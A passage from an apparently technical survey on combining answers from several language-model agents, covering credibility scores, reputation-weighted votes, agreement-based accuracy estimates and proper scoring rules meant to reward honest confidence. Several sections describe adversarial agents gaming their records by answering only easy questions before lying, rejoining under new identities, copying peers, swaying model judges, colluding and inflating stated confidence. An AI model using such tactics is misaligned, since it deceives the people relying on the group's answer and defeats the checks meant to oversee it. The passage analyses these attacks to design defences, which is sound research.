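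Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of two honest agents and three adversaries on four benchmarks, with three small models as agents and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Showing the coordinator the credibility scores changed its accuracy by −7 to +51 points, with most gains between 5 and 20. Credibility scoring beat a majority vote on multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions but did worse on the GSM8K word problems, even though adversaries were in the majority. One reason is that the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they were easier to outvote than their number suggests.

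The system depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 (3B) cut the best GSM8K result by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, which GPT-4o mini also judged poorly, the team was right 12% to 16% of the time, while one of its agents working alone was right 32% of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a better judge were available, giving it the task directly might be more effective.

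*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a committee of graders instead of one judge. Nine models answer each question, and the committee gives every answer a score from −100 to 100 and an uncertainty. The averages go into a table with one row per agent and one column per subject. For a new question, another model reads all the answers and the table, then writes a combined answer. The graders had reference answers written by people for science questions, but only a list of criteria for research proposals.

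| Method | Improvement over the average single model on science questions | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted vote | 3.7% | 4,830 |
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 4,830 |
| Debate | 11.0% | 14,510 |
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 5,360 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.4% | 15,310 |

Mixture-of-Agents passes answers through several layers of models that combine and rewrite them. In this test, confidence-weighted voting did worse than voting that ignored confidence. The comparison between Roundtable Policy and the two voting methods is less informative, because a model that writes a new answer can improve on all the answers it reads, whatever weights it is given.

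Yao and colleagues found that the length of the agents' track records mattered more than the strength of the model that combined their answers. With only one round of graded history, the group did worse than its average member. The graders agreed well with one another on science questions (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72) but poorly on proposals (0.15 to 0.26). On open-ended writing, an agent's record may therefore depend largely on which graders score it.

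*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the voters grade each other. Fifteen volunteers from seven countries scored ten models to set the starting weights. After that, the model leading each round rates the others on answer quality and apparent honesty, and a mixture of the two ratings becomes their voting weight. An answer wins if voters with more than two thirds of the weight judge it at least as good as their own. The paper proves its guarantees for networks in which at most a third of the models are faulty. That limit applies to the number of models rather than their weight, so a few faulty models with high ratings could hold more than a third of the weight.

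In *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each agent estimates its peers' reliability separately for each question. It stores past debates, retrieves those most similar to the current one, and averages whether each peer was right, giving more weight to cases where the peer's answer resembled the peer's current answer. For example, if a peer was right in cases with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 and wrong in one with 0.8, its score is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. Answers from peers scoring above 0.55 get a "high confidence" label, and answers from peers scoring below 0.45 get a "low confidence" label. The experiments used benchmark answer keys to decide who had been right, though the researchers say a verifier model or the result of running code could be used instead.

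These labels replace the agent's own claim during the discussion, so the method is relevant to the persuasion problem described earlier. But a score based on a few similar cases is much noisier than one that meets the data requirements above. In the example, one different result on the middle case would have raised the score from 0.6 to 1.0.

### How an agent can game its record

Weighting votes by past accuracy shifts an agent's incentive from inflating its confidence to inflating its accuracy record, which it can do in at least four ways.

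**Earning trust on easy questions.** An agent that may decline questions can earn a high weight by answering only easy ones. If it gets 190 of 200 right, its log-odds weight is 2.94. Three honest agents that answer everything and are right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54. The first agent can then submit a false answer to a question that matters to its owner and outvote all three. Its record falls to 190 of 201 and its weight to 2.85, which is still above 2.54. It can win five votes this way before the honest agents outweigh it.

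Multiplicative updating penalizes false answers faster, since each one can halve an agent's weight, but it rewards declining questions even more. After 100 questions, an honest agent with 30 mistakes has had its weight halved 30 times, while an agent that declined all the hard questions may have had its weight halved only five times.

The designer can stop this by grading all agents on the same questions and treating a declined question as a guess. This requires extra calls and removes the benefit of letting an honest agent admit that it doesn't know. Alternatively, the designer can count only questions on which the agents disagreed, so that no agent earns credit for what they all know, but the record then grows more slowly.

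None of this stops an agent that answers honestly until it reaches the question whose outcome it is trying to manipulate. Stan and Napoletano tested an extreme case, in which two of three models turned hostile after the system had learned their weights. Accuracy fell to 17%, compared with 37% for a plain majority, because the weights favored the hostile models. Relearning the weights on recent graded questions raised accuracy to 45% when the two models had been hostile in 20% of those questions, and to 72% when they had been hostile in all of them.

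Frequent relearning requires a steady supply of graded answers, and short windows produce noisy weights. A window of 50 answers can reveal that an agent has become hostile, but it is too short to distinguish an accuracy of 0.7 from 0.6. Only a cap on the weight an agent can receive, however good its record, protects against the first false answer, but the cap also underweights agents that really are excellent. A cap of 2.20 would have prevented the agent in the example above from outvoting the three honest ones.

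The adversaries can also change from question to question. When Stan and Napoletano simulated debates in which two randomly chosen seats were hostile on each question, every seat's record looked equally bad. At moderate levels of hostility, none of the methods that read the debate did better than a majority vote.

An agent with a bad record can escape it by rejoining under a new identity, if new identities are easy to create. Under the log-odds formula, this raises its weight from negative to zero. Under the credibility system, its credibility could rise from 0.05 back to 0.5. Multiplicative updating is the most vulnerable, because established agents' weights only shrink. After 20 mistakes, an honest agent's weight is about one millionth, and a newcomer that starts at 1 would decide every vote.

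A designer should therefore give new agents zero weight at first and grade their answers without counting them. A new agent that is right 90% of the time would need about 30 graded answers to be distinguished from one that is right 60% of the time, and the group can't use its answers in the meantime. Owners can also enter several agents, each with an honest record. Five copies of an agent that is right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03, although they provide no more evidence than one copy. Limiting the total weight of each owner's agents prevents this, but only if the designer can find out who owns them.

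An agent that can see others' answers before submitting its own can copy the best one and earn the same record. This can make the vote less accurate even if the copier never lies. Suppose a strong agent is right 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20, while three independent agents are each right 75% of the time and have a combined weight of 3.30. When the three agree with each other but disagree with the strong agent on a two-option question, their answer is right in 75% of these cases and wins the vote. If a copier with a weight of 2.20 joins, the strong agent's answer wins by 4.39 to 3.30, even though it is right in only 25% of these cases.

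The best defence is to collect all answers before any agent sees the others, and to grade only those. The accuracy records then leave out any benefit of discussion. The designer can also look for agents that make the same mistakes. Two independent agents that are each right 90% of the time are both wrong on about 1% of questions, while an agent and its copy are both wrong on 10%. Over 200 graded questions, the independent pair would share about two mistakes and the copies about 20. The check will also flag honest agents that run on the same model, but their votes need a discount too, because they share mistakes.

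**Influencing the judge.** When a model grades the answers, an agent can improve its record by writing answers the judge rates highly. Forceful false arguments often fooled the judges in the persuasion experiment described earlier. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution scores from the agents to discourage gaming, but an agent doesn't need to see its score to write persuasively. Where agents rate each other, two of them can also agree to give each other high ratings.

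A designer can show the judge only the agents' final answers, compare those answers with a key, or run the code an agent wrote. These checks work only for questions with short or testable answers. For other questions, the designer could use several graders from different developers and have people review a random sample of their verdicts. This costs more and is slow enough that the weights will lag behind the agents' behaviour.

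### Votes whose right answers nobody learns

Some votes are never graded, for example because the right answer is a matter of opinion or is impractical to check. A designer can still estimate accuracy from how often agents agree, if their errors are independent.

Consider two-option questions, and let $g_{ij}$ be the share of questions on which agents $i$ and $j$ give the same answer. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

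$$g_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Rearranging this gives $2g_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$. With three agents, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, and the solution for agent 1 is

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}$$

In the earlier example, the agents have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The strong agent agrees with each weak one on 58% of questions, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. The formula gives $(2p_1 - 1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $2p_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.9$, which is the strong agent's true accuracy. The method uses only the agents' answers, but it needs many of them. Measuring the weak agents' 52% agreement to within one percentage point would take about 10,000 questions.

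Ai and colleagues estimate accuracies similarly, by finding the values that best reproduce how often each pair of answers from two agents occurs together. They then apply the log-odds rule to the estimates.

Ai and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no estimates of accuracy. It adapts surprising popularity, an idea that Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, which picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Here the predictions come from past agreement. Ai and colleagues show that this version does worse than majority voting, and they reverse it to get Inverse Surprising Popularity. The reversed rule predicts how popular an answer should be from what the other agents' past behaviour would imply if each had given a different answer from the one it gave.

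On two-option questions, the rule simplifies to a weighted vote in which agent $j$ has the weight

$$1 + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne j}(2g_{ij}-1)$$

An agent that agrees with the others more often than chance gets a little more than one vote. The weights stay close together, so the rule mostly breaks ties. With three agents, the rule can never overrule two that agree. In the simulation with accuracies from 0.6 to 0.9, the four agents split two against two on 21% of questions. The rule chose the better pair in most of those cases, which accounts for the whole improvement in accuracy from about 85% to 90%.

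On real questions, Ai and colleagues combined four models, including GPT-4o, without using any right answers.

| Task | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Log-odds weights estimated from agreement | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU, four options | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a maternal-health phone programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

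Both methods beat majority voting on all three tasks, but by less than 1.5 points. On MMLU, the best model alone did better than any combination, although a designer without the correct answers wouldn't know which model that was.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) developed a related idea, peer prediction, for rewarding people whose reports nobody can check. The system uses each person's report to predict what another person will report, and pays more when the prediction is good. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time on a two-option question. If one concludes that A is right, there is a 68% chance that the other will say A. The system predicts this with 68% probability if the first agent reports A, but only 32% if it reports B. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest report has an expected score of 0.218 and a false one 0.347,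 so an agent does better by reporting honestly as long as the other agent is honest too.

A designer could turn such scores into voting weights, but would need to know how the agents' answers depend on the truth. Both agents can also score better by always saying A, whatever they find, than by answering honestly. Every prediction then comes true, and both score 0.102. Shuffling the options separately for each agent stops them from coordinating on "the first option", but not on "the longest option" or an answer they agreed on in advance.

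### Shared errors and collusion

Methods that estimate accuracy without right answers give higher estimates to agents that agree with others, even when they agree because they share a mistake. Suppose the two weak agents in the example above run on the same model and always give the same answer, while each still agrees with the strong agent on 58% of questions. The formula then estimates the strong agent's accuracy at 58% and each weak agent's at 100%. The group follows the weak agents and is right 60% of the time, instead of the 90% it could reach by following the strong agent.

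Ai and colleagues' results also contain signs of shared errors. They collected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these, and voting with the estimated log-odds weights was right on 24.8%, about the rate of random guessing. Low scores were expected because of how the questions were selected, but they show how little agreement helps when models agree on a wrong answer. Using eight models instead of four also lowered accuracy on the full set, from 90.4% to about 88.5%. Adding weaker models could not have hurt if the weights had been right, because the optimal rule gives each agent only as much weight as its evidence warrants.

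A coalition can produce the same pattern on purpose. Stan and Napoletano tested a standard method that estimates reliability from agreement alone. With one adversary among three models, the method was right on 66.4% of true-or-false claims, compared with 57.3% for majority voting. With two adversaries, it was right on 17.5%, compared with 36.9% for majority voting, because the adversaries agreed with each other and the method rated them as reliable.

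The mistake can't be detected from the agreement data. On two-option questions, replacing every agent's accuracy with its opposite, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so the data fit two opposite accounts of which agents are honest. In the experiment, choosing the other account would have given 82.5% accuracy. Ai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every agent does at least as well as guessing, but an adversary does worse. With four options, the symmetry disappears, but the method can still follow adversaries. On MMLU, it followed the two adversaries on all 1,500 questions and was right 0.1% of the time.

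A small number of graded answers resolves the ambiguity. By the earlier calculation, 20 are usually enough to distinguish an agent that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 20%. If the real questions have no checkable answers, a designer can mix in similar questions that do, though an agent that can spot the test questions will answer only those honestly. Without any graded answers, agreement-based weights are a reasonable choice for independent agents from trusted sources. If most agents are colluding, a plain majority vote would also fail, but in Stan and Napoletano's test it failed less badly than agreement-based weights.

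## Scoring agents so that honest confidence pays

A designer who can grade agents' answers can also score the confidence stated with them, which a record of right and wrong answers does not capture. The scoring rule should give an agent its best average score when it reports the confidence it actually has. The scores can then determine the agent's weight in later votes or its reward.

### Why the Brier score favours honest reports

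Suppose an agent believes its answer is right with probability $q$ and states a confidence of $r$. Under the Brier score, it loses $(1-r)^2$ if the answer is right and $r^2$ if it is wrong. Multiplying out and rearranging gives its expected loss:

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2 = q(1-q)+(r-q)^2$$

If an agent believes its answer is correct with probability $q$ and states confidence $r$, its expected Brier loss is $q(1-q)+(r-q)^2$. The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if $r=q$, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. An agent that believes 0.6 but states 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.33 instead of 0.24.

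Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the agent instead loses the distance between its stated confidence $r$ and the outcome, which is $1-r$ if it is right and $r$ if it is wrong. Its expected loss, $q(1-r)+(1-q)r$, is linear in $r$. With a belief of $q=0.6$, it expects to lose 0.48 by stating 0.6 and 0.40 by stating 1.0, so this score rewards false certainty.

The logarithmic score pays $\ln r$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-r)$ for a wrong one, so higher is better. The expected score is $q\ln r+(1-q)\ln(1-r)$. Its slope, $q/r-(1-q)/(1-r)$, is positive below $q$ and negative above it, so the best report is again $r=q$. A misreport costs

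$$q\ln\frac{q}{r}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

The table compares the two rules for an agent that believes 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.311 |
| 0.99 | 0.152 | 1.175 |
| 1.0 | 0.160 | Infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near certainty, where log-odds weights give an agent that inflates its confidence the most influence. Raising a report from 0.99 to 1.0 adds only 0.008 to the expected Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic score, one wrong answer at 1.0 brings an infinite penalty, so a designer who uses that score should cap reports at a value such as 0.99.

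Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, reviews the geometry behind all such rules. An honest agent's expected score, plotted against its belief, forms a curve. If an agent reports $r$, its expected score lies on the straight line that touches the curve at $r$, whatever it actually believes. If the curve is strictly convex (it bends upwards everywhere), that line lies below the curve at every belief other than $r$, so an agent with any other belief expects a higher score from reporting that belief honestly.

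*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that there is roughly one proper scoring rule for every strictly convex curve. All of these rules make honest reporting the best strategy, but they differ in how much they reward gathering information first. For example, an expert who can flip a coin repeatedly to learn its bias will stop after a different number of flips under different rules. The choice of rule therefore matters if agents can search the web or run code before they answer.

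### Weights that follow the scores

The simplest way to turn scores into weights is to multiply an agent's weight after each graded question by the probability it assigned to the right answer. This factor replaces the fixed penalty that multiplicative updating applies to a wrong answer. The logarithm of the weight is then the sum of the agent's logarithmic scores.

An inflator and its honest twin give the same answers to two-option questions and are right 60% of the time, but the inflator always states a confidence of 0.99 and the twin states 0.6. When they are right, the inflator's weight grows relative to the twin's by a factor of $0.99/0.6=1.65$. When they are wrong, it shrinks by a factor of $0.4/0.01=40$. The inflator's relative weight therefore falls by a geometric average factor of $40^{0.4}/1.65^{0.6}\approx 3.2$ per question. If they start with equal weights, the inflator has 0.28%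 of the twin's weight after three right answers and two wrong ones.

The method also limits how far the group's score can fall below the best agent's. If every agent starts with a weight of 1 and the group's probabilities are the linear pool with the current weights, the probability the group gives to the right answer is the total weight after the question divided by the total before it. Over a run of questions, the product of these probabilities is the final total divided by the number of agents, $N$. The final total is at least the best agent's weight, so the group's total logarithmic score is at most $\ln N$ below the best agent's. For five agents the limit is 1.61, however many questions they answer.

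An agent that maximizes its expected weight may still inflate its confidence. The expected multiplier on its weight is $qr+(1-q)(1-r)$. For a belief of $q=0.6$, this is 0.52 with an honest report of $r=0.6$ and 0.60 with a report of $r=1.0$. The agent in the example that reports 0.99 has a 7.8% chance of getting all five questions right and ending with 12 times its twin's weight. Otherwise, it ends with less than a fifth of its twin's weight.

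### Experts who want to gain weight

*Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (Bayarri and DeGroot, 1989) studies this gamble among experts who report probabilities to a decision maker. The decision maker then updates each expert's weight according to what happened. The experts choose their reports to end up with as much weight as possible, and honesty is always their best choice only if they value weight in certain ways.

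An agent does best by reporting its confidence honestly if it values the log-odds of its share of the total weight. The odds are the agent's weight times the probability it gave to the right answer, divided by the sum of the same product over all other agents. Their logarithm is the agent's logarithmic score, which honest reporting maximizes in expectation, plus terms the agent can't influence.

An agent that values its share directly behaves differently, and its best report depends heavily on group size. Suppose all agents have equal weight, one of them believes its answer with probability 0.6, and the rest give 0.5 to each of two options. In a group of two, the best report is 0.601, which is almost honest. In a group of five it is 0.75, and in a group of ten it is 1.0. In a large group, a high report that turns out to be correct barely changes the total weight, so the agent keeps nearly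 all of the gain.

A similar problem affects the Brier score when the system rescales the weights to add up to 1. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) considers an update that multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\times\text{loss}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose one agent thinks an event has a 50% chance and four others put it at zero. If the event happens, the other four lose a lot of weight, so the first agent's share of the total grows. It therefore gains by reporting a higher probability than it believes. With $\eta=0.5$, its best report is about 58%.

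### Betting influence instead of money

Wagering mechanisms, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2008, remove the incentive to gamble. Each agent stakes some of its own currency on its report, and agents with below-average losses win currency from the rest. Freeman and colleagues used voting weight as the currency. If $w_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the weight, $\ell_i$ its Brier loss and $\bar\ell$ the weighted average loss, the new weight is

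$$w_i\,\bigl(1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is now the fraction of its weight that each agent stakes. In this example, the third agent has claimed 0.99 for the wrong one of two options.

| Agent | Weight before | Probability given to the right answer | Loss | Weight after, staking everything | Weight after, staking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.560 | 0.506 |
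| Second | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.381 | 0.308 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.060 | 0.186 |

The total weight stays at 1, so the weights need no rescaling that could distort the incentive. An agent's report affects its new weight only through its own loss, multiplied by $-\eta w_i(1-w_i)$. Reporting $r$ while believing $q$ therefore lowers the agent's expected weight by $\eta w_i(1-w_i)(r-q)^2$, so an honest report maximises the expected weight itself. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within a broad class of update rules, only those that amount to such a wager are truthful.

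Freeman and colleagues also proved a limit on the group's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single agent. With $N$ agents and $T$ questions, regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or about 80 for five agents and 1,000 questions. They tested the update on a public contest to forecast American football games, with 267 games in a season. It did almost as well as the standard update, which can reward misreporting. Hedge, which can also reward misreporting, did better than both. All the methods received the same reports, so the test didn't measure the benefit of honest reporting.

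Making honest reporting the best strategy slows the penalty for inflated confidence. Suppose an agent has a weight of 0.2 and a 10% stake. If it is 60% confident but states 99%, it loses about 1.2% of its weight per question compared with honest reporting, so it takes roughly fifty questions to lose half. Multiplying weights by the probability given to the right answer removes two thirds in one question. This faster rule suits a designer who mainly wants to limit an inflator's influence, while the slower one suits agents that respond to incentives.

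The guarantee is also much weaker if the designer can grade only one agent per question. Freeman and colleagues' version for that case limits regret to about 1,010 for five agents and 1,000 questions. No group can lose more than 1,000 over that many questions, so the limit provides no guarantee. In their tests, however, this version performed close to a standard method.

### Contests that only the best score wins

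A proper score can also stop rewarding honest confidence when only the highest scorer gets a prize. Suppose ten agents each believe the same answer has a 60% chance of being right. If they all report 0.6, they tie and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 0.61 instead, it wins outright whenever the answer is right, which is 60% of the time, and its expected Brier score worsens by 0.0001. The others then have a reason to report even higher confidence.

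*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), an extended version of a 2018 paper by Witkowski and colleagues, describes this distortion and notes that forecasters in real competitions do misreport. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference. A designer who gives all future questions to the agent with the best score runs the same kind of contest.

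To remedy this, Witkowski and colleagues proposed a lottery on every question. In the version that Freeman and colleagues adapted, agent $i$ wins a question with probability $(1-\ell_i+\bar\ell)/N$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $\bar\ell$ is their unweighted average loss. Two agents with losses of 0.16 and 0.36 would have chances of 55% and 45%. The agent that wins the most questions wins the contest. An agent's chance falls linearly as its own loss rises, so honesty gives it the best chance on every question.

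The lottery adds a lot of luck. An agent that is always right and certain, competing against one that always states 0.5, wins each question 56% of the time and would lose about one contest in ten after 100 questions. But the lottery makes honesty the best strategy even for an agent that plans ahead, while the weight-betting update does so only for an agent that looks no further than its next weight. Freeman and colleagues still expect betting to work better in practice, because the gains from planning ahead were tiny in their examples. They left open whether the lottery guarantees low regret. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses combining low regret with truthfulness for agents that plan ahead.

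### When the same number also decides the vote

The agents in these models care about their scores or their future weight. In a confidence-weighted vote, an agent's stated confidence also affects which answer wins the current round, and a proper score doesn't offset the benefit of influencing that result.

Zhou and colleagues prove how small the benefit can be. Suppose the system selects agents whose confidence is above a cutoff, selection is worth $b$ to an agent, and $\eta$ is now the weight on its Brier score. Raising a report by $d$ to cross the cutoff gains $b$ and costs $\eta d^2$, so it pays whenever

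$$b>\eta d^2$$

For example, suppose an agent believes 0.60 and the cutoff is just under 0.65. With $\eta=1$, stating 0.65 lowers its expected score by $0.05^2=0.0025$, so any benefit above 0.0025 makes the false report worthwhile. In Zhou and colleagues' web-search experiments, selection was worth 1 and $\eta$ was 1, so an agent gained by crossing any cutoff. Deterring the agent in the example would have required an $\eta$ of at least 400, and deterring one only 0.01 below the cutoff would have required 10,000. No finite $\eta$ deters every agent, because an agent can always be closer to the cutoff.

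If an agent is uncertain about the other agents' reports, the sharp cutoff disappears, but the agent still has an incentive to inflate its confidence. Suppose winning the vote is worth $b$ and each extra unit of confidence raises the agent's chance of winning by $s$. The agent's best strategy is then to inflate its report by $bs/(2\eta)$. For example, if $b = 1$, $\eta = 1$, and each extra 0.1 of confidence adds two percentage points to the chance of winning, then $s = 0.2$ and the agent inflates by 0.1. Boutilier similarly finds that decision makers who keep their decision rule secret reduce misreporting but do not eliminate it.

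The prospect of losing future weight deters inflation even less. In the weight-betting example, an agent that states 0.99 instead of 0.6 lowers its expected future weight by 0.0024 of the group's total. If winning the current vote is worth more to the agent than that, it benefits from inflating its confidence.

### Cancelling the benefit

Boutilier proposes paying the agent a proper score minus whatever the agent gains from the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, he gains from predicting rain. The mayor can deduct the value of that gain from his fee whenever she chooses the hall.

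If $G$ is the agent's benefit from the outcome and $S$ its score, the payment is

$$T=-G+\eta S$$

The agent's total is $G+T=\eta S$, which depends only on the score. Boutilier proves that every truthful payment, like $T$, is a proper score minus the agent's benefit from the decision. A designer who ignores the benefit can't make honesty the best choice for every belief.

The agent doesn't need to know the decision rule in advance. The designer can publish the score and promise to deduct the agent's benefit from whatever decision follows. But an agent that expects to get its preferred outcome without reporting will stay silent unless the payment is large enough to make up for the deduction. The payment needed is largest when the agent's interests directly oppose the decision maker's, so Boutilier recommends choosing experts whose interests are small or already aligned with the decision maker's.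 This gives designers a reason to leave out agents whose owners care about the answer.

### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

Zhou and colleagues add two further terms to Boutilier's payment. Their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM) pays agent $i$

$$T_i=-G_i-p_i+\frac{z_i}{\epsilon_i}\Bigl[x_i\,y_i+\eta S(r_i,y_i)\Bigr]$$

- $-G_i$ cancels the benefit of selection, as in Boutilier's rule.
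- $p_i$ charges the agent for the value it displaces. This is the total reported value the other agents would have had without it, minus what they have with it.
- $x_iy_i$ pays the agent the value of its place, $x_i$, if its contribution turns out to be right ($y_i=1$).
- $\eta S$ is the proper score, $1-(r_i-y_i)^2$ in their experiments.
- $z_i/\epsilon_i$ allows for rare checking. The designer grades each contribution with probability $\epsilon_i$, sets $z_i$ to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and divides the payment by $\epsilon_i$ to keep its average the same.

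The table shows expected payoffs, including the benefit of selection, for an agent whose actual confidence is 0.60. It assumes that there is one place, that selection is worth 1, and that the best rival states a confidence just under 0.65.

| Payment | States 0.60, not selected | States 0.65, selected |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.760 | 1.758 |
| Score with compensation | 0.760 | 0.758 |
| APSM | 0.760 | 0.708 |

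With compensation, an agent loses only 0.0025 by making the false report. Under APSM it loses 0.0525, because it is charged 0.65 for displacing the rival and expects to earn back only 0.60. An agent whose true confidence was 0.80 would be charged the same 0.65 and expect to gain 0.15. The charge depends only on the other agents' reports, so an agent can't lower it by changing its own.

The score is still necessary because, without it, an agent is paid the same for any report that leads to the same selection. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent whose belief was 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without losing money.

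Zhou and colleagues tested APSM only on selection, but the formula also covers a vote with summed confidences if the supporters of the winning answer count as selected. In the opening example, A leads B by 1.4 to 1.1, and the second B agent writes 1.0 instead of 0.6 to make B win. Without that agent, A would have led by 1.4 to 0.5, so the agent's charge is the difference, 0.9. The agent expects to get back 0.6 for being right and loses 0.16 on its score, so lying lowers its expected total by 0.46. The formula doesn't directly apply to log-odds weights, because it assumes that the system adds up the reports themselves.

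### What happened when agents could see the payoffs

Zhou and colleagues also tried the two compensated payments in their experiment with the payoff tool, which showed agents a table of expected payoffs without marking the best one.

| Payment | Average distance from first confidence | Excluded agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as first confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
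| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Score with compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both compensated payments almost eliminated the distortion. Compensation alone did better than APSM on two of the three measures, probably because its payoffs were easier to follow. Models picked the highest-paying report 93.7% of the time under compensation alone and 86.7% under APSM.

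These results don't show that the models understood why honest reports had the highest payoff, because the tool calculated the payoffs from the agent's first confidence and the table showed that reporting it was best. The average distances of 0.007 and 0.014 are far smaller than the 0.185 by which agents drifted when asked again with no reward, so the table seems to have removed ordinary variation as well as inflation. The experiment without a calculator didn't include a compensated payment, so it is unknown whether only describing one in the prompt would have worked.

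APSM's advantage appears when agents calculate their payoffs badly. When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs in a software replay, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under compensation and 11.2% under APSM. A larger score weight could close this gap, but it would have to be around $\eta=8$, which would also multiply the score's audit variance by 64. With perfect calculation, the two payments gave the same selections.

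Honest reports and accurate beliefs are separate problems. In another replay, Zhou and colleagues first let the agents correct their beliefs together, which cut the average Brier loss from 0.414 to 0.198 but also lowered the ranking quality of the selected documents from 0.453 to 0.364. Strategic reporting under the Brier score alone then lowered ranking quality to 0.301. APSM preserved the corrected beliefs and kept ranking quality at 0.364, but it couldn't recover the quality lost in the correction.

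### A small error in the assumed benefit

Both payments require the designer to know what selection is worth to the agent. Suppose the designer deducts 1 and the true benefit is 1.05. Under compensation, the remaining 0.05 outweighs any Brier penalty below 0.05, so an agent gains by raising its report by up to $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$. In the one-place example, APSM limits this to about 0.05, because the displacement charge grows in proportion to the gap, while the Brier penalty grows with its square.

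If the true benefit of selection is 0.95 and the designer deducts 1, a selected agent ends up 0.05 worse off. An agent just above the cutoff then gains by understating its confidence, so deducting too much also rewards dishonest reports.

In Zhou and colleagues' replay, an error of 5% cut the share of queries with the right selection from 100% to 46.5% under APSM and to about 15% under compensation. They also prove that no score weight works in every case, because even a tiny leftover benefit is enough to make an agent misreport its confidence if it is close enough to the cutoff. The assumption is realistic when the platform hands out the benefit itself, such as a quota of queries. It is much less realistic when the benefit is influence over a decision, which may be worth different amounts to different owners and on different questions.

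### The cost of checking only some answers

Checking one answer in ten doesn't change the average payment, because the designer multiplies the payments that depend on the outcome by ten. But compared with checking every answer, it raised the variance of the payments by a factor of 15.4 in the web-search task and 30.1 in a task where agents diagnosed database faults. In just over half of the queries, the designer checked none of the six agents' answers.

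Rare checks may not save any work. Averaging out 15.4 times the variance takes 15.4 times as many queries, so checking one answer in ten means checking about 1.5 times as many answers in total. In the database task, it means checking about three times as many. Rare checks make sense if the designer wants to keep the expected incentives right, but not if the designer needs to learn quickly which agents to trust.

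The designer has to choose which answers to check without looking at the reports, and the checks must include answers that lost. If the designer graded only the winners, an agent could avoid a bad score by losing, or get a good one by inflating its confidence to be selected. Large, erratic rewards also give agents that dislike risk a reason to move their reports towards 0.5, which the theory doesn't account for because it assumes that agents care only about their average reward.

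### What a payment means to a language model

A language model has no use for money, so the designer has to decide what the payment is.

The score can be a reward during training. This fits the theory best, because training pushes the model towards reports with a higher average reward, whether or not the model wants anything. If the same training also rewards the model for winning votes, that benefit will have to be cancelled in training too. Only someone who trains the model can use this option, which rules it out for most agents that other people own.

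It can also be a score described in the prompt. Describing a Brier penalty removed about two thirds of the inflation in the experiment without a calculator, but models' responses vary. In the earlier experiment on penalties for wrong answers, models kept answering when the stakes made it irrational. An owner's hidden instruction can also override a score that isn't backed by an actual payment.

Weight in future votes is the only reward a designer can always offer, because the designer controls the vote. Its effect on behaviour may be indirect. A model that doesn't remember earlier questions has no reason to protect its weight unless its prompt mentions it, but its owner may notice the weight falling and change the prompt. The user in Arghal and colleagues' game has only this kind of power. She can stop hiring the agent but can't fine it, and that wasn't enough to keep the agent honest.

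Score-based weights are useful even when they don't change what agents report. If an agent always states 0.99 and is right 60% of the time, its weight falls sharply even if neither the agent nor its owner cares. When the designer doesn't know the agents' motives, this is a more dependable reason to score them than the hope of changing their reports.

### Adversaries with goals outside the vote

Zhou and colleagues make three assumptions that an adversary can violate: each agent's answer is fixed before it reports its confidence, agents maximise their average payment one round at a time, and the designer knows the benefit of selection.

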